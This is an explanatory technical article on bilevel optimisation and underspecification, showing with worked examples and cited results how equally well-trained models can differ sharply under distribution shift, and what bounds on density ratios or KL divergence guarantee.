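# Equally good training solutions under distribution shift, and what worst-case selection guarantees

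## Training problems with many solutions, and test data that differ from training data

In supervised machine learning, a model is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a patient record, into a prediction. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and training is the search for weights that make the predictions match a set of labelled examples. A loss function measures how far a prediction is from its label. For numerical labels, the usual loss is the squared difference between the two, and the training loss is the average loss over the examples. The goal, however, is a low expected loss on data not used in training.

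Training a small model on plenty of data usually has one best solution. In a modern neural network, many different settings of the weights reach the same lowest training loss, so the training loss can't be used to choose among them. Yet the resulting models can make different predictions when the inputs come from another hospital or another camera.

### Training and tuning as two nested problems

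Hyperparameters, written $\lambda$, are quantities an engineer sets before training starts, such as the number of layers in a network or the strength of a penalty on large weights. They can matter as much as the choice of model. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative) in which other researchers tuned seven hyperparameters of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. The tuned classifier reached 91.56% accuracy, against 92.22% for the best neural network in the comparison.

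The standard way to choose $\lambda$ is to hold out a validation set, train once for each candidate $\lambda$, and keep the one whose model has the lowest validation loss. Ridge regression, an example in *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (2018), is about the simplest case. It fits a linear model with squared loss plus a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ on the weights $w$. Minimising the training loss over $w$ and $\lambda$ together fails because the penalty can only raise that loss, so the search always picks the smallest $\lambda$ allowed. In the sentiment example, as Franceschi and colleagues point out, $\lambda$ would be $10^{-5}$ whatever the training set.

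So there are two problems, one inside the other:

$$\min_{\lambda}\; L_{\text{val}}(w_\lambda)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad w_\lambda\in S(\lambda)=\arg\min_{w}\, L_{\text{train}}(w,\lambda).$$

The inner problem, on the right, is fitting the weights to the training data for fixed hyperparameters. The outer problem is choosing the hyperparameters, or other outer variables, by the resulting model's loss on validation data. Bilevel optimisation, the general name for an outer problem whose objective depends on the solution of an inner one, predates its use in machine learning. Pujara and Sinha (2025), in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*, describe a leader who anticipates a follower's best response, such as a government that sets an incentive for farmers to use less fertiliser. *Select-then-differentiate* (2026) lists safe fine-tuning and the reweighting of training data for large language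 models among recent applications in machine learning.

The solution set $S(\lambda)$ contains all weights that reach the minimum training loss under $\lambda$. If its members have different validation losses, $\lambda$ has no single score and the formula above is ambiguous, which is why Pujara and Sinha put the outer "min" in quotation marks. The two classical repairs are optimistic selection, which scores $\lambda$ by the lowest validation loss in $S(\lambda)$, and pessimistic selection, which uses the highest. They agree when $S(\lambda)$ has only one member, as most work on bilevel algorithms assumes.

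Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, found that neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic definition describes what the common algorithms return. Practical software returns whichever solution the inner training run reaches. This depends on the starting weights and on the training algorithm's implicit bias, its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others with equal training loss. A cold start restarts inner training from the same initial weights after each outer step, while a warm start continues from the current weights.

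### Why the solution set has many members

A strictly convex loss guarantees a single solution. A loss is strictly convex if its value at the midpoint between any two different weight vectors is lower than the average of its values at those two vectors. Two minimisers are impossible because the point halfway between them would have a lower loss than either. Ridge regression with $\lambda>0$ has a strictly convex loss, but the guarantee no longer holds if the penalty is removed or the linear model is replaced with a neural network.

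The most familiar reason a training problem has many solutions is that the model has more weights than examples. Fitting $n$ examples exactly imposes $n$ equations on $d$ weights. In a linear model with $d>n$, if the equations have a solution, the solutions form a flat set of dimension at least $d-n$. With 1,500 weights and 1,000 examples, the weights can therefore move in at least 500 independent directions without changing the fit. Large networks often fit every training example with zero loss, which is called interpolation. Their solution sets are curved rather than flat. Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Superquantile–Gibbs Relaxation for Minima-selection in Bilevel Optimization*, note that $S(\lambda)$ typically has many members in deep learning, and that researchers have observed connected sets of minima.

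If two features carry the same information in every training example, a model can shift weight from one to the other without changing the training loss, however many examples there are. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, which a classifier can label perfectly using either the animal or the background. The paper also cites a real case from chest X-rays, where the correlation is imperfect. Many images of patients with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it, so a classifier can end up detecting drains. It then does worse on untreated patients, who are the ones it is meant to identify.

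Some losses are designed to be flat over a range of predictions. The hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y f(x))$ for labels $y=\pm1$, is zero when the prediction $f(x)$ has the right sign and an absolute value of at least one. If a line separates the two classes and every training prediction exceeds one in absolute value, the line can move slightly while the loss stays at zero. Apaydin Ustun, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Tuning Through Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization*, study linear classifiers with this loss and with upper and lower limits on the weights. Their inner problem is a linear program, which can have several optimal solutions, and they expect this ambiguity to matter most when data are scarce.

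Engineers rarely train a large model all the way to the minimum. They stop when the budget runs out or progress slows, so training could plausibly produce models outside $S(\lambda)$ as well as those in it. The near-optimal set, also called a Rashomon set, contains all weights whose training loss is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.

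Definitions of the set of equally good models vary. Apaydin Ustun and colleagues use a relative tolerance, a training loss of at most $(1+\varepsilon)$ times the minimum, which allows no extra loss when the minimum is zero. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) measures the loss on held-out data instead, and separates the full set from an "empirical" one that contains only the models a given training procedure produced. The worst model in the full set may well be one that no real training run would return.

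### Different weights, same function

Much of this multiplicity is harmless because it comes from weight settings that give the same output on every possible input, so no change in the data can separate them. For example, reordering the neurons of a hidden layer along with their weights doesn't change what the network computes. Neither does some rescaling, if the network uses the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Since $\max(0,2z)=2\max(0,z)$, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts $d!$ reorderings and $d$ free scaling factors for a layer of $d$ neurons. A layer of ten neurons therefore has more than 3.6 million reorderings. A penalty on squared weights distinguishes many of the rescaled copies, because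 their weights differ in size, but not the reordered ones.

The weaker ties are the ones to worry about. In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) distinguish weight changes that preserve a network's function everywhere, those that preserve its output only on a particular batch of data, and those that preserve only its expected loss over a particular distribution. They warn that networks related by the third kind of change should perform similarly on that distribution but may not on others.

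The number of solutions is therefore a poor guide to how much the choice among them matters. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* distinguishes how many near-optimal models exist, how much their predictions differ, and how much they rely on different input features. Models that rely on different features can make the same predictions as long as those features agree. For example, the animal classifier and the background classifier make identical predictions on every photograph in the training set.

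### Training, validation and test distributions

Let $P$, $V$ and $Q$ be the distributions of the training, validation and test data, where "test" means whatever inputs the model faces in use. Textbooks typically assume that all three are the same, but splitting one dataset at random guarantees only that $P=V$. Distribution shift is a difference between $P$ and $Q$, and a model's shifted error is its expected loss on $Q$.

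The joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ can be written as $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$ or as $p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines three standard kinds of shift by which of these factors changes between the training distribution $p$ and the test distribution $q$. Another kind of shift concerns groups within the data.

- Covariate shift changes the inputs and keeps the relation of label to input: $q(x)\neq p(x)$ but $q(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)$. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that engineers train on daytime images and deploy at night.
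- Label shift changes how common each label is and keeps the look of each class: $q(y)\neq p(y)$ but $q(x\mid y)=p(x\mid y)$. Taking a diagnostic model from a specialist clinic to general screening would be a case, provided that sick people look the same in both places.
- Concept shift changes the relation of label to input: $q(y\mid x)\neq p(y\mid x)$ while $q(x)=p(x)$. It can occur when a class depends on a frame of reference, as "expensive" does for a flat.
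- Subpopulation shift changes the proportions of groups. In the version of Lee and colleagues, $P$ and $Q$ are mixtures of the same groups with different mixture weights. Patients with and without a chest drain are two such groups.

Real shifts often combine these categories. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) discusses a case in which the joint distribution of the label and some features changes, while the distribution of the remaining features, given the label and the shifted features, stays the same.

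Covariate shift assumes that $q(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)$, but this helps only for inputs that occur under $P$. If the training data contain no photos of cows in deserts, they don't determine what label such a photo should get, and a classifier that uses the background fits them as well as one that uses the animal.

This is the core of what D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call underspecification, in which the training setup does not distinguish between models that behave differently on $Q$. They contrast it with structural failure, in which a model must have the fault to do well on $P$. For example, one skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect knowledge that is missing from the image itself, in which case the best possible predictor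 on $P$ has to use them. Under underspecification, a model that does well on both $P$ and $Q$ may be in the near-optimal set, but nothing in the setup selects it. According to *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), the usual symptom is that scores vary between training runs that differ only in random seed.

### A two-feature example

A very small model already shows the problem. Each input has two numerical features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. In training they are always equal, $x_1=x_2$, with mean square $\mathbb{E}_P[x_1^2]=1$. The label is $y=x_1$. The model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and the loss is squared error. Because the features are equal, the prediction on training data is $(w_1+w_2)\,x_1$, and the training loss comes to

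$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[(w_1x_1+w_2x_2-x_1)^2\big]=(w_1+w_2-1)^2 .$$

Every pair with $w_1+w_2=1$ has zero training loss. There are no hyperparameters yet, so the solution set $S$ is this whole line. It contains $(1,0)$, which uses only the first feature, and $(0,1)$, which uses only the second. It also contains $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(3,-2)$. The model has only two weights, and the loss is calculated on the full distribution $P$ rather than a finite sample, so the ties don't come from an oversized model or too little data. Different points on the line give different functions that agree wherever $x_1=x_2$, whereas reordering a network's neurons is harmless because it leaves the function unchanged. At test time $x_2=-x_1$, and the label is still $x_1$.

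Three different worst cases arise in problems like this one, and they are easy to confuse because each puts a maximum inside a minimisation. Pessimistic selection takes the worst case over equally good models. It holds $V$ fixed and scores $\lambda$ by $\max_{w\in S(\lambda)}L_V(w)$, where $L_V$ is the loss on validation data. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) takes the worst case over test distributions. As Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) define it in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, the user specifies a set of distributions and looks for the decision, here a choice of weights, whose worst expected loss over that set is lowest. The third worst case is over accounts of how labels arise. It applies under partial identification, when several accounts fit the training data, which therefore determine the risk under shift only to within a range. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025),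 in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, take the highest risk over both the accounts that agree with the training data and the test distributions possible under each. In the two-feature example, pessimistic selection moves $(w_1,w_2)$ along the line while the labels stay $y=x_1$. DRO keeps $(w_1,w_2)$ fixed and varies how $x_2$ relates to $x_1$. The third worst case also keeps $(w_1,w_2)$ fixed but allows for the possibility that the labels were always $y=x_2$.

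## Why models that fit equally well differ on shifted data

In linear regression, one formula gives the cost of a shift for every member of the solution set. Suppose that labels follow $y=w^{*\top}x+\text{noise}$, where $w^*$ holds the true weights and the noise has mean zero and the same variance at every input. Suppose also that the shift changes only the inputs, so that this rule holds under both $P$ and $Q$. Then for either distribution, written $D$, the expected squared loss of weights $w$ is

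$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[(w^\top x-y)^2\big]=(w-w^*)^\top\Sigma_D\,(w-w^*)+\text{noise variance},\qquad \Sigma_D=\mathbb{E}_D[xx^\top].$$

The cross term between the noise and the weight error vanishes because the noise averages to zero at every input. $\Sigma_D$ is the second-moment matrix of the inputs. For a unit vector $u$, $u^\top\Sigma_D u$ is the mean square of the inputs along $u$, which is zero if the inputs are always zero in that direction. The choice of weights affects only the first term, called the excess error, because it cannot reduce the noise variance. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) evaluates regression methods by their excess error on the test distribution.

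### Directions that training leaves free

A weight vector $w$ has minimal loss on $P$ exactly when $\Sigma_P(w-w^*)=0$. The solution set is therefore $w^*$ plus every vector $v$ with $\Sigma_P v=0$. Training inputs have no component along these vectors, so moving the weights along them changes no training prediction. On $Q$, moving from $w^*$ to $w^*+v$ increases the loss by $v^\top\Sigma_Q v$. This increase is positive if $Q$ has inputs with a component along $v$, and it grows with the square of the distance moved.

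In the two-feature example, the true weights are $w^*=(1,0)$. The features are equal in training and opposite at test time, and $x_1$ has mean square 1 in both cases, so

$$\Sigma_P=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The free direction is $(-1,1)$, since $\Sigma_P(-1,1)^\top=0$. Any solution on the line $w_1+w_2=1$ differs from $w^*$ by $w_2\,(-1,1)$, and its shifted error is

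$$w_2^2\,(-1,1)\,\Sigma_Q\,(-1,1)^\top=4w_2^2 .$$

The shifted error is 0 for the weights $(1,0)$, 1 for $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and 4 for $(0,1)$, although all three have zero training loss. It is 16 for $(3,-2)$ and has no upper limit along the line. A model that always predicts zero has a shifted error of 1, a quarter of the error of $(0,1)$. An engineer who has only the training data can't calculate any of these numbers, because the rule $y=x_2$ would have produced the same data and would reverse the ranking of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

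When a linear model has more weights than examples, some directions are free even though $P$ has inputs along them. Unlike in the two-feature example, more data from $P$ removes these free directions. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) reports simulations of this case using minimum-norm interpolation, which picks the exact fit with the smallest weights. The simulations kept the training distribution fixed and gave the test distribution more variance along either the major directions, where training inputs vary most, or the minor ones. Excess error rose with both kinds of shift, but in every setting it fell roughly in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of training examples $n$ grew.

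Weight errors can greatly increase the test loss even along directions that the training data partly constrain. Suppose the inputs have mean square $\sigma^2$ along some direction under the training distribution $P$ and $\tau^2$ under the test distribution $Q$. A weight error along that direction that adds $\varepsilon$ to the loss on $P$ then adds $\varepsilon\tau^2/\sigma^2$ to the loss on $Q$. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) bases its analysis on such ratios between the eigenvalues of the second-moment matrices of $P$ and $Q$.

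Suppose the second feature in the two-feature example is instead a slightly noisy copy of the first in training, $x_2=x_1+0.1z$, where $z$ is independent noise of variance 1. The training loss is now strictly convex, and $(1,0)$ is the only solution. But the weights $(0,1)$ have a training loss of just 0.01, and their shifted error is still 4, which is 400 times as large. So a unique minimum gives little protection if training stops slightly short of it, or if the sample is too small to detect a difference of 0.01. Nearly duplicate features are common in some fields. D'Amour and colleagues note that many of the genetic variants used to predict a patient's traits are almost collinear.

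### The same mechanism in a nonlinear model

D'Amour and colleagues also give an example from epidemiology, in which the free direction is a curve. The standard SIR model divides a population of $N$ people into susceptible, infected and recovered. With $S$ susceptible and $I$ infected people, the number infected changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I-\frac{I}{D},$$

where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is here the average length of an infection. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so $S/N\approx1$ and infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta-1/D$. Early data determine only this difference, much as the training data in the two-feature example determine only the sum $w_1+w_2$.

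In the SIR epidemic model, an infection that lasts $D=10$ days with transmission rate $\beta=0.4$ per day and one that lasts $D=0.5$ days with $\beta=2.3$ per day both grow at 0.3 per day at first. The standard formula for the share of the population infected at the peak, $1-(1+\ln \beta D)/(\beta D)$, gives about 40% for the first and under 1% for the second. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic with this model and fitted $\beta$ and $D$ to the early part of the curve, so the model they fitted was exactly right. Fits that matched the early data equally well still predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart, depending on the value of $D$ at which the fitting procedure started.

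Decision policies can diverge in the same way as predictive models. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes five policies that behaved identically on a task with five jobs but had different success rates when the number of jobs rose.

### A shift that harms one model and spares the others

In the examples so far, some models are better than others for an easily stated reason, such as using the right feature. D'Amour and colleagues analyse a neural network where there is no such reason. It has one hidden layer of $N$ neurons. The first-layer weights $W$ are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the second-layer weights $\theta$, so the prediction is $\theta^\top\sigma(Wx)$ with activation function $\sigma$. Inputs are drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, and the label is a noiseless linear function $\beta_0^\top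 x$. With more neurons than examples, many choices of $\theta$ fit the data exactly. They study the one with the smallest norm, which gradient descent finds when it starts from $\theta=0$.

Two networks with independent draws of $W$ differ only as two runs with different random seeds would. D'Amour and colleagues study them in the limit where the numbers of examples, neurons and input dimensions grow in fixed proportion. In this limit the two networks have the same error on $P$, but they make different mistakes. Over a wide range of network sizes, the mean squared difference between their predictions is close to twice the error of either one. A factor of exactly two would mean their errors are uncorrelated.

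This makes it possible to construct a shift against one particular network, with first-layer weights $W_0$, by adding the same small vector $x_0$ to every input. The shift changes the network's prediction by approximately $\mu_1(W_0^\top\hat\theta)\cdot x_0$, where $\hat\theta$ is the trained second layer and $\mu_1$ is a constant that depends on the activation function. It changes the correct label by $\beta_0\cdot x_0$. D'Amour and colleagues point $x_0$ along the part of $W_0^\top\hat\theta$ perpendicular to $\beta_0$, so the network's predictions change but the correct labels don't. Without the perpendicularity condition, the shift could have a large component along $\beta_0$ and would harm other networks too.

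For inputs with 80 dimensions, the error of the targeted network roughly tripled, while the error of an independently drawn network hardly changed. A linear model shows why. Adding $x_0$ to inputs with mean zero and $\Sigma_P=I$ gives $\Sigma_Q=I+x_0x_0^\top$, so the error from a weight error $v$ rises from $\|v\|^2$ to $\|v\|^2+(v\cdot x_0)^2$. If $x_0$ has length $\Delta$, the error grows by a factor of $1+\Delta^2$ when $x_0$ points along $v$, but by an average factor of only $1+\Delta^2/80$ when $v$ points in a random direction. With $\Delta^2=2$, the targeted model's error triples and a random model's rises by 2.5% on average. This shift has length 1.4, while a typical input has length about 8.9.

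The result is an asymptotic calculation, and whoever constructs the shift must know $W_0$ and $\hat\theta$. There is no reason to expect a new camera or a new hospital to produce a shift aimed at one network. But every minimum-norm network in this setting has its own direction of shift that makes it do badly, so which of the equally good networks does best depends on the shift, and better selection can't find one that is safe under every shift.

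Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, derive a similar relation for linear classifiers under attack. Their attacker moves each input a distance $\eta$ in the direction that most harms the best-fitting classifier $\hat w$. The margin of another classifier $w$, meaning its prediction multiplied by the correct label $\pm1$, then falls by $\eta\|w\|\cos(w,\hat w)$. If the two weight vectors are at right angles, attacking one does not change the other's margin. Hsu and colleagues suggest that an organisation that keeps several near-optimal models can therefore switch to a different one after an attack. The models must differ in the right way, because classifiers whose boundaries are parallel to that of $\hat w$ share its weakness. Hsu and colleagues found the same pattern in sparse decision trees, where the trees whose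 predictions differed most from the best tree's tended to withstand attacks on it best.

### Shifts that do little harm

A large shift can be harmless. In the two-feature example, suppose the test inputs are ten times as large as the training inputs but the features are still equal. Every solution on the line still has zero error, because $Q$ puts no weight on the free direction. For classifiers, Hsu and colleagues use the fact that on any dataset, the error rates of two classifiers differ by at most the share of inputs on which they disagree. A shift can therefore give two equally good classifiers different error rates only if the shifted data includes inputs on which they disagree.

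Small shifts are also safe, as Hsu and colleagues prove for losses between 0 and 1 and shifts that change only the inputs. They measure the size of a shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the old distribution to the new one, which is the average under the old distribution of the logarithm of the ratio of old to new density. If this divergence is at most $\varepsilon^2/8$, then any model whose expected loss is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best on the old distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of the best on the new one.

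The proof goes through total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Because the loss lies between 0 and 1, switching distributions changes a model's expected loss by at most this distance. Pinsker's inequality bounds the distance by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which here is at most $\varepsilon/4$. Write $L$ and $L'$ for the expected loss on the old and new distributions, $f^*$ and $g^*$ for the best models on each, and $f$ for the model in question. Then

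$$L'(f)\;\le\; L(f)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{4}\;\le\; L(f^*)+\tfrac{3\varepsilon}{4}\;\le\; L(g^*)+\tfrac{3\varepsilon}{4}\;\le\; L'(g^*)+\varepsilon .$$

The first and last steps switch distributions. The second step holds because $f$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best on the old distribution, and the third because no model does better than $f^*$ on that distribution.

The condition is very strict. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, or five percentage points of error rate, the KL divergence can be at most $0.05^2/8\approx0.0003$. If the only change is a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations in the mean of one normally distributed feature, the divergence is $\delta^2/2$, so $\delta$ can be at most 0.025. If 100 independent features all shift by the same amount, the limit for each is 0.0025. A change of hospital or camera would probably exceed these limits many times over.

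The two-feature example is far outside the theorem's range. Its training and test inputs overlap only at the point where both features are zero, so the divergence is infinite. If only a fraction $\pi$ of the test inputs had opposite features and the rest were distributed like the training data, the divergence would be $-\ln(1-\pi)$, and the theorem would allow about three such inputs in 10,000. The proof needs only a total variation distance of at most $\varepsilon/4$, which would allow 1.25% of test inputs to have opposite features. Either way, the theorem would apply only if the squared loss were capped at 1.

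Even where it applies, the guarantee is only relative to the best model. Hsu and colleagues point out that a shift can make the task harder for every model, so a model within $\varepsilon$ of the best can still perform poorly. They also prove a counterpart for finite datasets with the 0–1 loss, which counts mistakes. If two datasets of $n$ examples differ in at most $K$ of them, every model in the near-optimal set of one is also in the near-optimal set of the other when the second set's tolerance is $2K/n$ larger.

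### Treating the inner solution as a function

Many weight settings can give the same function, so working with functions instead of weights might remove the ambiguity. *Functional Bilevel Optimization for Machine Learning* (Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel, 2024) takes this approach. Its inner problem searches over prediction functions $h$, and a neural network serves only to approximate the solution.

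The advantage is that common losses are strongly convex in the function even when they are far from convex in the weights. Strong convexity is a stricter form of strict convexity, in which the loss at a midpoint must be lower than the average at the two ends by at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance between them. For the squared loss and any two functions $h$ and $g$, the gap is exactly a quarter of the squared distance:

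$$\tfrac12 L(h)+\tfrac12 L(g)-L\!\left(\tfrac{h+g}{2}\right)=\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(h(x)-g(x))^2\big].$$

The inner problem has only one solution for each value of the outer variables, as with any strictly convex loss. For plain squared loss, this solution is the average label at each input, $h^*(x)=\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]$.

Uniqueness also helps with computation. Many bilevel algorithms compute the derivative of the inner solution with respect to the outer variables by solving a linear system that contains the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. In the two-feature example this matrix is $2\Sigma_P$, which has no inverse, so the system doesn't have a unique solution. The corresponding operator in function space multiplies a function by 2, so it is easy to invert. Petrulionyte and colleagues therefore differentiate in function space first and introduce neural networks afterwards.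 They tested the method on instrumental variable regression, which estimates the effect of a treatment when a hidden factor influences both treatment and outcome. With 5,000 training examples it beat the leading specialised method, and standard algorithms that differentiate with respect to the weights did notably worse.

However, the solution is unique only on inputs from $P$. The distance in the formula above is an average over $P$, so the theory counts two functions that agree on all inputs from $P$ as one function. In the two-feature example, $h(x)=x_1$ and $h(x)=x_2$ are the same element of the function space, because $x_1=x_2$ throughout training. The inner problem therefore has one solution, but that solution includes predictors with shifted errors of 0, 1 and 4. Working with functions removes harmless ties, such as those between networks that differ only in the order of their neurons,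 but not the ties that matter under shift.

### Bounded density ratios

The same gap would make the outer problem meaningless if the validation data contained inputs outside the range of the training data, because the inner solution is undefined there. Petrulionyte and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the input density of the outer data, divided by that of the inner data, never exceeds some constant. Both of their experiments use the same distribution for the two, so the ratio is 1.

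The assumption gives a simple bound on shifted error. Let $r(x)=q(x)/p(x)$ be the ratio of test density to training density, and suppose $r(x)\le B$ everywhere. Let $e$ be a model's mean squared distance from the average label $h^*(x)$ under $P$. If the shift changes only the inputs, $h^*$ is the same function under $Q$, and

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(h(x)-h^*(x))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_P\big[r(x)\,(h(x)-h^*(x))^2\big]\le B\,e .$$

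Suppose a group of patients makes up 1% of the training data and 10% of the test data. The ratio is 10 for this group and below 1 for everyone else, so $B=10$. A model with $e=0.02$ then has a squared error of at most 0.2 on $Q$, and the error equals 0.2 if the model errs only on the small group. If the group is missing from the training data, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound.

When $e=0$, the bound is zero for any $B$. So if the ratio is bounded, models that match $h^*$ perfectly on all of $P$ can't differ on $Q$. This doesn't cover a network that only fits its training examples perfectly, because its error over all of $P$ is usually above zero, and the bound multiplies that error by $B$.

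A bounded density ratio is sufficient to limit error on shifted data, but not always necessary. If a single normally distributed feature with variance 1 moves from mean 0 to mean $\delta$, the density ratio is $e^{\delta x-\delta^2/2}$, which is unbounded for any nonzero $\delta$. Yet a linear model's excess error grows by a factor of only $1+\delta^2$, because the feature's mean square goes from 1 to $1+\delta^2$. Because the model is linear, its fit at common inputs also determines its predictions at rare ones. The density-ratio bound assumes nothing about the shape of the function, so it requires training data wherever there are test data.

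### What the 2026 bounds for bilevel least squares cover

Function-space methods leave open how much data a bilevel problem needs when the inner model is a large neural network. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues, 2026) answers this for problems in which both levels use squared loss. The outer variables $\omega$ are the parameters of a model $g_\omega(z)$. The inner problem is to predict $g_\omega(z)$ from a separate input $x$, so its solution is $h_\omega(x)=\mathbb{E}[g_\omega(z)\mid x]$. The outer problem is to adjust $\omega$ so that $h_\omega(x)$ is close to the label $y$.

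The gradient of the outer loss depends on just two unknown functions, $h_\omega(x)$ and the average label $b(x)=\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]$. El Khoury and colleagues estimate each with its own network. They need to train the network for $b$ only once, because $b$ doesn't depend on $\omega$. Their first theorem bounds the average squared size of the outer gradient over $K$ steps. Up to constants, the bound is

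$$\frac{1}{\eta K}+(e_h+e_b)+\frac{\eta}{n_g},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $n_g$ is the number of fresh examples per step, and $e_h$ and $e_b$ are the mean squared errors of the two estimated functions, with $e_h$ taken at the worst value of $\omega$. More steps shrink the first term and smaller steps shrink the third. Only better estimates of $h_\omega$ and $b$ can shrink the middle one.

They then bound $e_h$ and $e_b$ for two-layer ReLU networks. Apart from logarithmic factors, each error falls with the number of examples $n$ as

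$$n^{-\frac{s(p+1)}{s(p+1)+p}},$$

where $p$ is the number of input dimensions and $s$ measures the smoothness of the function to be learned. For $p=2$ and $s=0.7$, one of the cases in their simulations, the exponent is about $-0.51$, so halving the error takes about four times as much data. The slower of the two rates dominates the total, which is a reason to collect more data for whichever function is harder to learn. In simulations with 100 to 25,600 examples, the errors fell at the predicted rates.

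These are bounds on the gradient, and a small gradient means the algorithm has nearly stopped improving, which can happen at a poor solution. The bounds also require extremely wide networks, which stay close to their initial weights and behave like a fixed-feature method. Training stops before the networks fit every example, so the bounds don't cover the interpolating solutions that make $S(\lambda)$ large.

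The inner and outer data also share one input distribution, and $e_h$ and $e_b$ are averages over it. If test inputs came from a distribution $Q$ whose density ratio to this one is at most $B$, and the relations between $x$, $y$ and $z$ stayed the same, both errors would grow by a factor of at most $B$, by the argument above. For test inputs like those in the two-feature example, where the ratio is infinite, the bounds do not limit the error.

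## How far equally good models differ in practice

Researchers usually measure how far equally good models differ by training the same model several times and changing only the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, did this with Granite-Speech-2B, a model that transcribes speech. They trained it further on 460 hours of audiobook recordings from the LibriSpeech corpus, using six seeds. The six models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on LibriSpeech recordings kept out of training, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers.

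Of the six models, the one with the lowest error rate on LibriSpeech had the highest on Common Voice, so an engineer who chose the best model on held-out LibriSpeech data would have deployed the worst one for Common Voice. This would happen one time in six by chance, so it isn't evidence that doing better on LibriSpeech makes a model worse on Common Voice.

Ginjala and colleagues kept the audio encoder and the base language model fixed and trained only the roughly 53 million weights that connect and adapt them. Every run started from the same released values of those weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the examples and dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. The researchers then retrained four of the models without dropout and measured gaps in error rate between groups of speakers. The standard deviation of these gaps across seeds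 was 78% to 96% of its value with dropout. The order of the examples is therefore probably the main cause of the variation across seeds, although small differences in the order in which the hardware adds numbers may also contribute.

There is no clear evidence that a single failed run caused the wide range. No run looked bad on LibriSpeech, and a Grubbs test, a standard check for outliers, found none, though with only six values it can detect only extreme outliers. Harder speech explains part of the spread. Relative to the mean error rate, the standard deviation between seeds was 1.1% on clean LibriSpeech recordings, 4.7% on more difficult ones and 18.6% on Common Voice.

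The pattern recurred in an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. Across three seeds, its error rates differed by at most 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 on Common Voice. Ranges tend to grow with the number of runs, so the two models' spreads on Common Voice are closer than they look. If error rates are roughly normally distributed, the earlier model's range of 8.57 points from six runs suggests a standard deviation of about 3.4, and the range of 2.66 from three runs suggests about 1.6.

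More varied training data reduced the effect of the seed. For comparison, Ginjala and colleagues also varied how strongly the model compresses audio, and compared the two effects across 30 combinations of a speaker attribute and a measure of unequal error rates. With 460 hours of data, the seed caused more variation than compression in 23 of the 30 combinations. With 960 hours, including 500 hours of more difficult LibriSpeech recordings, it did so in only 6. Quantity alone doesn't seem to explain this, because going from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings increased the spread between seeds by a factor of 1.37. Training for longer also increased the spread, by a factor of 1.20 on their main measure. An experiment meant to separate variety from quantity was inconclusive.

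### Retraining and stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues established a way to measure these differences in their study of underspecification. They retrain a model with a small change, usually to the seed, and confirm that the resulting models score alike on held-out data from the training distribution. They then compare the models on stress tests, which probe a particular behaviour or shift. Retraining finds only some of the near-optimal models, so the spread in their stress-test scores is a lower bound on the spread across all near-optimal models.

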